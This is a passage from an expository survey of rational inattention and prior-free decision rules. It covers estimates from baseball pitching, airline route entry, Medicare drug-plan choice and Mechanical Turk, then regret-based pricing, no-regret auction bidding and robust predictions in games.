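| 1 | 61% | −0.09 |
| 2 | 56% | −0.90 |

Pitchers throw more fastballs when fastballs work better, but they don't adjust enough to remove the difference. The evidence is strongest at two strikes. At zero strikes, the estimated advantage falls close to zero when the comparison also controls in detail for who is batting, though the margin of error is wide.

Rational inattention can explain the partial adjustment. If w(s) is the advantage of a fastball in situation s, P(s) is the chance that the pitcher throws one there and p is the average chance, the Matějka–McKay rule gives

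w(s) = λ × {ln[P(s)/(1 − P(s))] − ln[p/(1 − p)]}

Since both sides of this equation can be measured from the data, λ is the slope of a line. Bhattacharya and Howard estimate it at 0.0014 wins across the 12 combinations of balls and strikes. At a market value of $10 million per win, they estimate that one yes-or-no question costs about $9,770. Finding out for certain which pitch is better would cost $9,755 per pitch if batters didn't respond, while pitchers' actual strategies cost $233 per pitch. These figures are rough, since comparing only zero strikes with two in the table gives a λ of about 0.0025, nearly twice as high.

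Players who made random errors would also respond only partly to payoffs. But under rational inattention, the two kinds of pitch must be about equally good on average across situations, because a pitcher who knew that fastballs were much better overall would throw only fastballs, without studying the situation. At the estimated λ, the average advantage can differ from zero by at most roughly 0.15 to 0.24 wins per 1,000 pitches. Bhattacharya and Howard estimate it at 0.01, with a standard error of 0.09. A model of random errors would allow a much wider range, so this near-zero estimate is their best evidence for rational inattention.

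Their other tests are less conclusive. Pitchers on teams that invest heavily in data analysis adjust 6–9% more to the situation, and pitchers aged 30 or over adjust about 20% less than younger ones. Adjustment is also about 6% weaker on days above 90°F. These results fit a higher λ for people who find it harder to process information, but older pitchers may also have fixed ideas about fastballs. The theory also predicts that the two pitches become equally good when the stakes are very high. The gap between them seems to shrink as the stakes rise, but the data are noisy, and the result isn't significant under one common measure of the stakes. Bhattacharya and Howard did not register their tests in advance and acknowledge that they can't prove they didn't select favourable ones.

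It is also unclear what the pitcher must work to learn. The score and the number of strikes are easy to see, and Bhattacharya and Howard recognise that the hard part is working out what they imply for the next pitch. Their λ therefore measures the effort of reasoning as well as of taking in facts, although the theory assumes that people reason without error.

The cost of attention may also change during a game. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* reports that umpires who put more effort into earlier decisions make more errors later, but that this effect disappears after the break between innings.

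### Airlines that don't know their profits

Economists can see which airlines fly a route, but usually not what each would earn there. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* models two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. A firm's profit depends on visible features of the market, on whether its rival enters and on a shock ε that it can study before deciding. If u is the firm's expected profit before the shock, given how likely its rival is to enter, its own chance of entering must satisfy

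P = E[P e^((u + ε)/λ) / (P e^((u + ε)/λ) + 1 − P)]

where E averages over the shock.

To separate the effect of competition from the firm's other profits, the economist needs a variable that affects only the rival's profit. In the airline data, that variable is the rival's share of the routes from the two airports. It changes how likely the rival is to enter, and the firm's response then shows how much competition matters.

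Entry probabilities alone can't identify λ, because doubling the profits, the shocks and λ together would leave them all unchanged. The framework therefore sets λ to 1. The airline application also sets the standard deviation of the shock to 1. Either one alone would only set the units, but together they amount to assuming that information is equally costly, relative to the uncertainty, for every airline.

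The application covers 7,882 American routes in 2010 and treats all low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as another. Low-cost carriers served 23% of the routes and the others served 77%. Low-cost carriers learn an estimated 0.036 nats of information on average, and the others learn 0.054. Youngjae Jeong, who developed the framework, attributes the difference to the low-cost carriers' focus on saving money. But the model assumes the same λ for both groups, so the estimates can't show that their costs of learning differ. In equilibrium, the amount a firm learns depends only on its chance of entering and falls to zero as entry becomes certain or impossible. The lower figure therefore suggests only that visible features of the route made low-cost carriers' decisions easier to predict.

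The next table compares these estimates with those from a model in which each airline already knows its own shock.

| Effect on profit from entering | Costly information | Own shock known |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost carriers: own share of routes at the airports | 16.4 | 62.9 |
| Other airlines: own share of routes at the airports | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Low-cost carriers: rival enters | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Other airlines: rival enters | −0.20 | −0.33 |

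An airline that learns little about the shock relies more on what it can already see, so airport share can strongly affect entry even if it has only a small effect on profit. An economist who assumes that airlines know their shocks needs an effect of airport share on profit almost four times as large to explain the same decisions. Under that assumption, the estimated effect of low-cost entry on other airlines grows much less, so the estimated importance of competition relative to airport share falls by more than half.

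These differences are errors only if the costly-information model is right. It fits the data better, with a log likelihood of −5,839 compared with −5,987, but the comparison favors it because its formula uses each airline's own entry probability, which Jeong has estimated flexibly from the same data. The other model's formula uses only the rival's entry probability.

### Three explanations for the same choices

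Suppose two insurance plans, A and B, have the same premium. Plan A would save half of the customers $100 a year in other charges, and plan B would save the other half $100. An economist sees that 60% of customers choose the plan that is cheaper for them. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Customers start with even odds and find learning costly, with a λ of $247.
- Customers know the charges exactly, but their liking for the two insurers varies.
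- Each customer is 90% sure that the plan a friend recommended is cheaper, although friends are right only 60% of the time. With a λ of $100, checking isn't worth the effort.

The choices look the same in all three cases, but they respond differently to a visible $25 cut in plan A's premium, or to free information about the charges when the premiums are equal.

| Explanation | Choose A after the premium cut | Choose the cheaper plan with free information |
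|---|---|---|
| Costly learning | 100% | 100% |
| Varied tastes | 52% | 60% |
| Strong, often mistaken prior | 50% | 100% |

In the first case, customers have so little reason to investigate that they choose based on a visible saving of $25. In the second, they already weigh all the costs, so $25 has a modest effect and free information has none. In the third, they are so confident in a mistaken belief that $25 doesn't change their choice, but free information corrects the mistake. To tell these cases apart, an economist needs variation both in something people already know and in how hard it is to learn the rest.

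### Choosing among too many insurance plans

*Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice* (Brown and Jeon, 2024) uses the first kind of variation to study how older Americans choose a Medicare prescription drug plan. Premiums are easy to compare, but what a person will pay at the pharmacy depends on their drugs and on complicated rules. No opponent is trying to mislead them, and how a person studies the plans doesn't change their prior.

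A fully informed person should give equal weight to a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected pharmacy costs. In Brown and Jeon's model, the weight on pharmacy costs depends on λ and on the stakes, which they define as the standard deviation of the person's prior about the hidden part of a plan's value. A dollar of pharmacy costs has 21% of the weight of a dollar of premium when the stakes equal λ, and 61% when the stakes are three times λ.

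The model also predicts that people choose worst when the stakes are moderate, because choosing a low premium usually works if pharmacy costs hardly differ between plans, and people do the research if they differ a lot. Brown and Jeon tested this on people who had to actively choose a plan because they were new or their old plan was no longer available. The same person was 2.3 percentage points less likely to pick the cheapest plan in a year when their stakes were in the second-highest fifth than in a year when their stakes were in the lowest fifth. For the highest fifth, the difference was only 0.9 points. Following the same people reduces the risk that the pattern comes from differences in taste, although a person's health and preferences may change together.

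Brown and Jeon estimate that full information would be worth $412 a year to the average person. Of this, $127 comes from not having to research plans. People would pay $72 more in premiums but $112 less at the pharmacy, a net saving of only $40. Most of the remaining $245 must come from better quality, lower risk and other plan features, and the size of these gains depends on how the model values those features.

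Removing the quarter of plans with the lowest average value would make people $55 a year better off, and about 80% of this gain would come from doing less research. In a standard model, removing plans can only hurt. Removing plans at random wouldn't help a rationally inattentive person, who can ignore any plan without effort. The gain depends on removing plans that are poor on average, because people then don't have to find out for themselves that those plans are poor. Brown and Jeon find that removing too many plans does harm, because people with different needs can no longer find a suitable one.

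### Separating λ from tastes and beliefs

Brown and Jeon assume particular mathematical forms for tastes and for how λ varies between people. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows how to avoid these assumptions in a model where people are unsure of their own tastes. The method requires a visible payoff that varies, something that changes λ but not the known payoff, and some cases where λ is close to zero.

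Suppose a task costs a worker $1 or $3 in effort, with equal probability. If finding out is free, half of the workers accept a wage between $1 and $3, and all accept a higher one. If λ is $0.50, nobody accepts less than about $1.34, and everybody accepts more than about $2.66. When learning is costly, workers rely more on the wage, which they can see, so acceptance rises from 0% to 100% over a narrower range of wages. Researchers can estimate how much tastes vary from cases where information is almost free, and then estimate λ from how much the range narrows in other cases.

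Wang applies the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Estimated information costs are close to zero when a posting specifies both what the worker must do and how much work there is.

| Cost of information | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.6% | 0.287 |
| Half as high | 8.9% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.9% | 0.037 |

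The elasticity measures how strongly acceptance responds when rewards double. Clearer postings would attract more workers but make them less sensitive to pay. The assumption that a clearer description affects only λ is weak, because better employers may write clearer descriptions, and workers may prefer their tasks for reasons other than clarity.

Wang also assumes that workers have a correct prior, which excludes the overconfident customers in the insurance example. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, drop that assumption and don't need cases with almost free information. They show that, with enough visible variation, an economist can recover how observed features affect payoffs, information costs and beliefs, even if the prior is unknown and possibly wrong. Choices also reveal the whole prior if there are no unobserved differences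 between people; otherwise, the economist has to assume that the prior is close to the true distribution to recover all of it.

### No test of a prior-free cost

None of these studies tests the entropy cost against a prior-free one. The baseball, airline, insurance and Mechanical Turk estimates all assume an entropy cost, as do Kristensen and Zhu's theoretical results. In an online appendix, Bhattacharya and Howard show that several of their predictions can fail under other posterior-separable costs, because a pitcher's response may then also depend on how common the situation is.

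The fixed-reference version of entropy has the same feature, but we can't tell it apart from the ordinary version using the baseball averages. With the three strike counts as the states, the ordinary version requires a λ of 1.9 thousandths of a win at zero strikes and 3.2 at two, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for the fixed-reference version with a uniform reference prior. Neither version gives the same λ at both counts, and the differences between the versions are well within the margin of error.

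More data like Wang's couldn't separate the two families of cost, because that requires choices under different priors, and the prior about the hidden part of the payoff is the same for every task. Brown and Jeon's data are more promising, because people with different stakes have different priors. An economist could fit a prior-free cost to the same choices and see whether it better explains how attention to pharmacy costs rises with the stakes.

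## Learners without a prior and predictions without a cost function

Economists use "prior-free" in three senses. It can describe a cost, such as a laboratory's fee, that is the same whatever the learner believes, though the learner still has a prior and uses Bayes' rule. It can describe a learner who assigns no probabilities to the states. It can also describe predictions that an analyst makes without choosing any cost function, even though the players in the model have priors and face learning costs.

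### Worst cases and regrets

Without probabilities for the states, a person can't work out a plan's overall expected payoff. They can still work out its expected payoff in each state θ, written U(d, θ) for plan d, and compare plans on that basis:

- the worst-case rule picks the plan with the highest value of min over θ of U(d, θ);
- the regret rule picks the plan with the lowest value of max over θ of [U\*(θ) − U(d, θ)], where U\*(θ) is the payoff of someone who knows the state.

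*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) traces the first rule to Wald's work in 1945 and the second to Leonard Savage's in 1951.

A firm can keep its old machine, worth 0, or switch to a new one worth an unknown amount μ. Each trial of the new machine shows μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and costs 0.001. The firm decides in advance how many trials to run.

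Under the worst-case rule, the firm keeps the old machine and runs no trials, however cheap they are. This guarantees a payoff of 0, and every other plan does worse if the new machine is bad enough.

The regret rule leads to a more sensible plan. Suppose the firm runs n trials and switches if the average result is positive. If μ is positive, the firm wrongly keeps the old machine with probability Φ(−μ√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and this mistake costs μ. The regret from mistakes is therefore

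μ × Φ(−μ√n)

Mistakes are common but do little harm when μ is near zero, and they are rare when μ is far from zero. Expected regret, the probability of a mistake times the loss it causes, is highest at μ = ±0.75/√n, where it is about 0.17/√n. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that, with normal data, no other way of using the results has a smaller maximum regret.

With the cost of n trials included, the largest regret is 0.17/√n + 0.001n. This is lowest at 19 trials, where it is about 0.058.

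For a Bayesian firm, the number of trials depends on the prior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, n trials raise the expected payoff by

0.399 × s²/√(s² + 1/n)

The table compares several firms.

| Firm | Prior for μ | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | none | 0 |
| Regret rule | none | 19 |
| Bayesian, fairly sure the new machine is better | mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 |
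| Bayesian, expecting a small difference | mean 0, standard deviation 0.33 | 18 |
| Bayesian, expecting a larger difference | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 13 |
| Bayesian, expecting a huge difference | mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 4 |

The third firm thinks there is a 98% chance that the new machine is better. Learning μ exactly would be worth only 0.00085 to it, less than the cost of one trial. The last firm is very unsure of μ but runs few trials, because it expects a difference so large that a handful will show which machine is better. No normal prior centred on 0 leads to more than 18 trials. The regret rule leads to 19 because it is based on the values of μ at which mistakes do the most damage.

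Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use the regret rule to decide whether to fund a second study after seeing the results of a first. From the first study's estimate and standard error, they calculate the maximum cost at which an equally precise second study is worthwhile. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median maximum was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had large and uncertain effects. Under the rule, a second study costing $500,000 would be worthwhile for only three programmes.

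They compare this with empirical Bayes, a method that estimates a prior from all the programmes together. When one programme's own estimate is imprecise, empirical Bayes relies mostly on that prior, so new data would rarely change its recommendation. This is also when the regret rule is most likely to recommend more research. Empirical Bayes is easier to justify if the other programmes are a good guide to this one, since it then avoids paying for evidence that would make little difference.

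### Setting a price without a prior

The sellers in the posted-price models knew the distribution of the buyer's value. In *Pricing without Priors*, Bergemann and Schlag (2007) study a seller who knows only the range of that value and follows the regret rule. Let the range be 0 to 1 and the production cost be zero. A seller who knew the value v would charge v, so the regret is v minus the revenue.

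Any fixed price p risks a regret of almost p, if the value is just below p, and of 1 − p, if the value is 1. The best fixed price is therefore 1/2, with a largest regret of 1/2. The seller can do better by choosing the price at random between 1/e (about 0.368) and 1, with density 1/p. If the value v is at least 1/e, the average revenue is

∫ p × (1/p) dp from 1/e to v = v − 1/e

The regret is then exactly 1/e for any value of at least 1/e. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but the seller's regret is less than 1/e because the seller could have earned at most that value.

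No pricing rule has a maximum regret below 1/e. Suppose the chance that the value is at least p were (1/e)/p for every p from 1/e to 1. This is the unit-elastic demand that Roesler and Szentes found for the buyer's best signal. No price would earn more than 1/e on average, while the value would average 2/e. The average regret would therefore be at least 1/e, so the regret must be at least 1/e for some value.

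If values are uniform, the random price earns 0.20 on average, while the Bayesian price of 1/2 earns 0.25. But if every buyer's value is 0.45, the Bayesian seller who assumed uniform values earns nothing, and the random price earns 0.08.

The two sellers would also pay different amounts to learn the value exactly. Knowing it would raise the Bayesian's average revenue from 0.25 to 0.5, so the Bayesian would pay up to 0.25. If the regret-rule seller pays c, their regret is c in every case, so they would pay up to 0.368.

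*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares these rules with a third, which maximises the lowest ratio of revenue to the best possible revenue. The table applies Hartline's formulas to a seller who knows that the value is between 1 and 10.

| Rule | Price | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of best possible revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
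| Ratio | 1 with probability 30%, otherwise random up to 10 | 0.30 | 30% | 6.97 |
| Regret | random from 3.68 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 3.68 |

A seller without a prior still has to decide which kind of failure matters most. The worst-case seller worries about buyers with low values, and the regret-rule seller worries about buyers with high ones. Hartline prefers the ratio when the seller doesn't know even roughly how valuable the item is, because it gives the same guarantee at every scale.

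### Bidders who learn from past auctions

Advertisers often let software bid for them in thousands of similar auctions. The software needs no prior about rival bids, because it can raise the probability of choosing bids that would have done well in past auctions. Computer scientists call such a method a no-regret rule if its average earnings per auction eventually match or exceed those of the best single bid, chosen with hindsight. Regret in this sense compares the method only with fixed bids, whereas Savage's regret compares a plan with what someone who knew the state would earn.

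*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports a simulation in which two such programs competed in repeated second-price auctions. The item was always worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. If both had bid their values, the higher-value bidder would have won and paid 0.5. That bidder won almost every time, but paid only about 0.27 on average.

This happens because the first program soon learns to bid above 0.5. The second program then loses with every bid between 0 and 0.5, so all these bids earn the same and it doesn't settle on 0.5. Its bids stay spread over the whole range, and they set the price.

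This gives users a reason to mislead their programs. An advertiser with a value of 0.4 would normally lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. If they tell their program that the item is worth 1, they win at an average price of 0.27 and gain about 0.13 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in first-price auctions, for a large class of no-regret rules, the price approaches 0.5 if the bids settle, and users then have nothing to gain by misleading their programs.

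The result for second-price auctions depends on how learning starts. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that bidders do learn to bid their values if they first have a phase of trying different bids. During that phase, the weaker bidder sometimes faces low rival bids and learns that bidding 0.5 is profitable.

A seller who knows that a buyer follows a no-regret rule can also exploit it. Suppose the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer, who can bid 0 or 1. In the first half of the auctions, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and in the second half charges 1 for it. A buyer who picks the bid with the best record so far keeps bidding 1, because the early gains of 0.5 per auction outweigh the later losses of 0.5 per auction until the end. The buyer pays 0.5 per auction on average and gains nothing overall.

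With a single known value, the seller could simply have charged 0.5. But *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) shows that a seller who offers more possible bids can take almost the full value from buyers with many different values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several competing buyers. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) offers a defence that changes the feedback the program learns from, so that in the long run the seller can earn no more on average than the best one-off auction would.

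### Bayesian objections and replies

Bayesians object that a learner who claims to have no prior behaves as if they had a strange one. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that worst-case and regret rules are typically the best plans for some "least favourable" prior, which depends on the decision. The firm that runs 19 trials behaves like a Bayesian who gives even odds to μ = 0.17 and μ = −0.17. If the cost of a trial rose from 0.001 to 0.008, the firm would run five trials under the regret rule, and the matching prior would put even odds on 0.34 and −0.34, even though the cost of a trial is no evidence about the machine.

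Defenders can reply that this prior only describes the rule mathematically and was never anyone's belief. The firm wants to limit its losses, and the plan that gives the best limit naturally depends on what trials cost. The Bayesian also has to defend a prior, and in the table above, reasonable-looking priors lead to anything from 0 to 18 trials.

A harder objection to answer is that these learners may want to change their plans once they have seen the data. Lim and Park give the example of a regulator who publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects one that meets every condition. A Bayesian who planned correctly would not want to change the plan. Without a prior, it isn't even clear how to reconsider the decision. If the firm considers every possible prior and updates each one, it ends up with every possible prior again, because some were extreme enough to outweigh any evidence.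 The random price has a similar weakness, because a seller who draws a price of 0.95 now risks a regret of 0.95 and would rather draw again.

The plan is easier to defend if the learner can commit to it, for instance by registering it publicly. Lim and Park also propose a compromise for learners who can't commit. The learner forms beliefs about what the data will look like, but not about the underlying state, and after seeing the data can use any statistical method, such as preparing for the worst case within a confidence region.

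The regret rule has another odd feature, which is that an option the person rejects can change which of the others they choose. Take three options with these payoffs:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 7 |

If only A and B are available and the person has to pick one outright, the largest regret is 4 for A and 6 for B, so they pick A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 7. The largest regrets are then 7 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so the person switches to B. A rationally inattentive person may also choose differently when a new option appears, but only because the new option changes what they learn. At any given belief, they still rank A and B the same way.

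Many sellers know something about demand but not its exact distribution, so Bergemann and Schlag, in *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, let the seller consider every distribution close to an estimated one. The worst-case rule then gives a single price, while the regret rule still gives a random one.

### Predictions for any cost of learning

Even an economist who is confident that people have priors may not know what learning costs them. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, Tommaso Denti and Doron Ravid ask which outcomes of a game could arise under some cost function. They make only three assumptions: acquiring no information has zero cost, a strictly more informative experiment costs strictly more, and a player who can run an experiment can also run any less informative one. Players' signals can be correlated because they may learn from shared sources, such as the same newspaper.

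In their model, nature fixes the prior, so an entropy cost and its fixed-reference version both meet these conditions. The predictions therefore hold whether or not the cost of a test depends on the prior. They don't cover cases like the ultimatum bargain, where a buyer inspects a seller's offer and the seller's strategy determines the prior.

An outcome here is the joint probability of every state and every combination of actions. Imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. Some cost function can produce the outcome exactly when it satisfies two constraints:

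- Obedience: no player can gain by taking a different action from the one recommended.
- Separation: if two recommendations leave a player with different beliefs about the state and the other players' actions, no single action is a best choice under both beliefs.

Obedience alone describes every outcome possible if players received their information for free. Separation follows from the cost of information. If one action were best after both recommendations, the player could reduce that cost by merging them, as the commuter did with two answers that both led to the bus. This is true even if the player had been taking different actions after the two.

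Denti and Ravid illustrate this with two investors, Ann and Bob, who can each fund project A, fund project B or leave their money in the market. Each project is equally likely to be the better one. Each investor gets 2 if both fund the better project, 1 if both fund the worse one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both see the same free coin toss, fund project A after heads and stay in the market after tails. This outcome is obedient. After tails, Ann knows that Bob will stay in the market, so she gets 0 whatever she does and may as well stay in the market too. But if she had to pay to see the coin, she could save the money and always fund project A. She would still match Bob after heads and would lose nothing after tails. Any cost of learning, however small, therefore rules this outcome out. The outcome in which both investors always stay in the market survives, but in every other surviving outcome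 neither ever does.

Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the market paid slightly less than 0, Ann would do better not to choose it, and the coin-toss outcome would also fail obedience. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, outcomes that satisfy both constraints come arbitrarily close to every obedient one. So without further assumptions, we usually can't tell from behaviour alone whether information was costly to acquire.

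Auctions are among the exceptions because their rules create many exact ties. Suppose everyone in a second-price auction knows that the item is worth 0.5 to a certain bidder. If that bidder learns for free that a rival will bid 0.8, they may bid 0.1, and if they learn that the rival will bid 0.2, they may bid 0.5. Each bid is a best choice given what the bidder knows. But a bid of 0.5 is a best choice in both cases, so the bidder wouldn't learn which case holds if learning had any cost function that meets the three conditions.

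Costly learning can leave people much worse off even when it doesn't change their behaviour. For a given outcome, a player's payoff after information costs can be as low as what they would get by always taking the best single action. Suppose the market pays slightly less than 0, and Ann and Bob always end up together on the worse project. Each earns 1 before paying for information. If Ann always funded project A without learning anything, she would match Bob half the time and earn 0.5. Information could therefore cost her up to 0.5, leaving her with 0.5. If information is free, every obedient outcome gives each investor at least about 0.6.

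This difference can matter for policy. Denti and Ravid consider investors who can attack a weak bank, which fails if enough of them do. Suppose there are ten investors and an attack costs each attacker 0.5. If the bank fails, each attacker gains 1 and each investor who held back loses 1. In the worst outcome with costly learning, all ten attack together a quarter of the time. Each would earn 0.125 on average if information were free. An investor who always attacked or never attacked would average −0.25, so each may spend up to 0.375 on learning when the others will attack.

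The total loss is 2.5 however many attackers it takes to bring the bank down, provided that no single investor can decide the result alone. A regulator who judges policies by their worst outcome and believes that information is costly for investors would therefore spend nothing on strengthening the bank. The regulator might spend something if they believed that information was costless, because the worst outcome can then depend on how strong the bank is.
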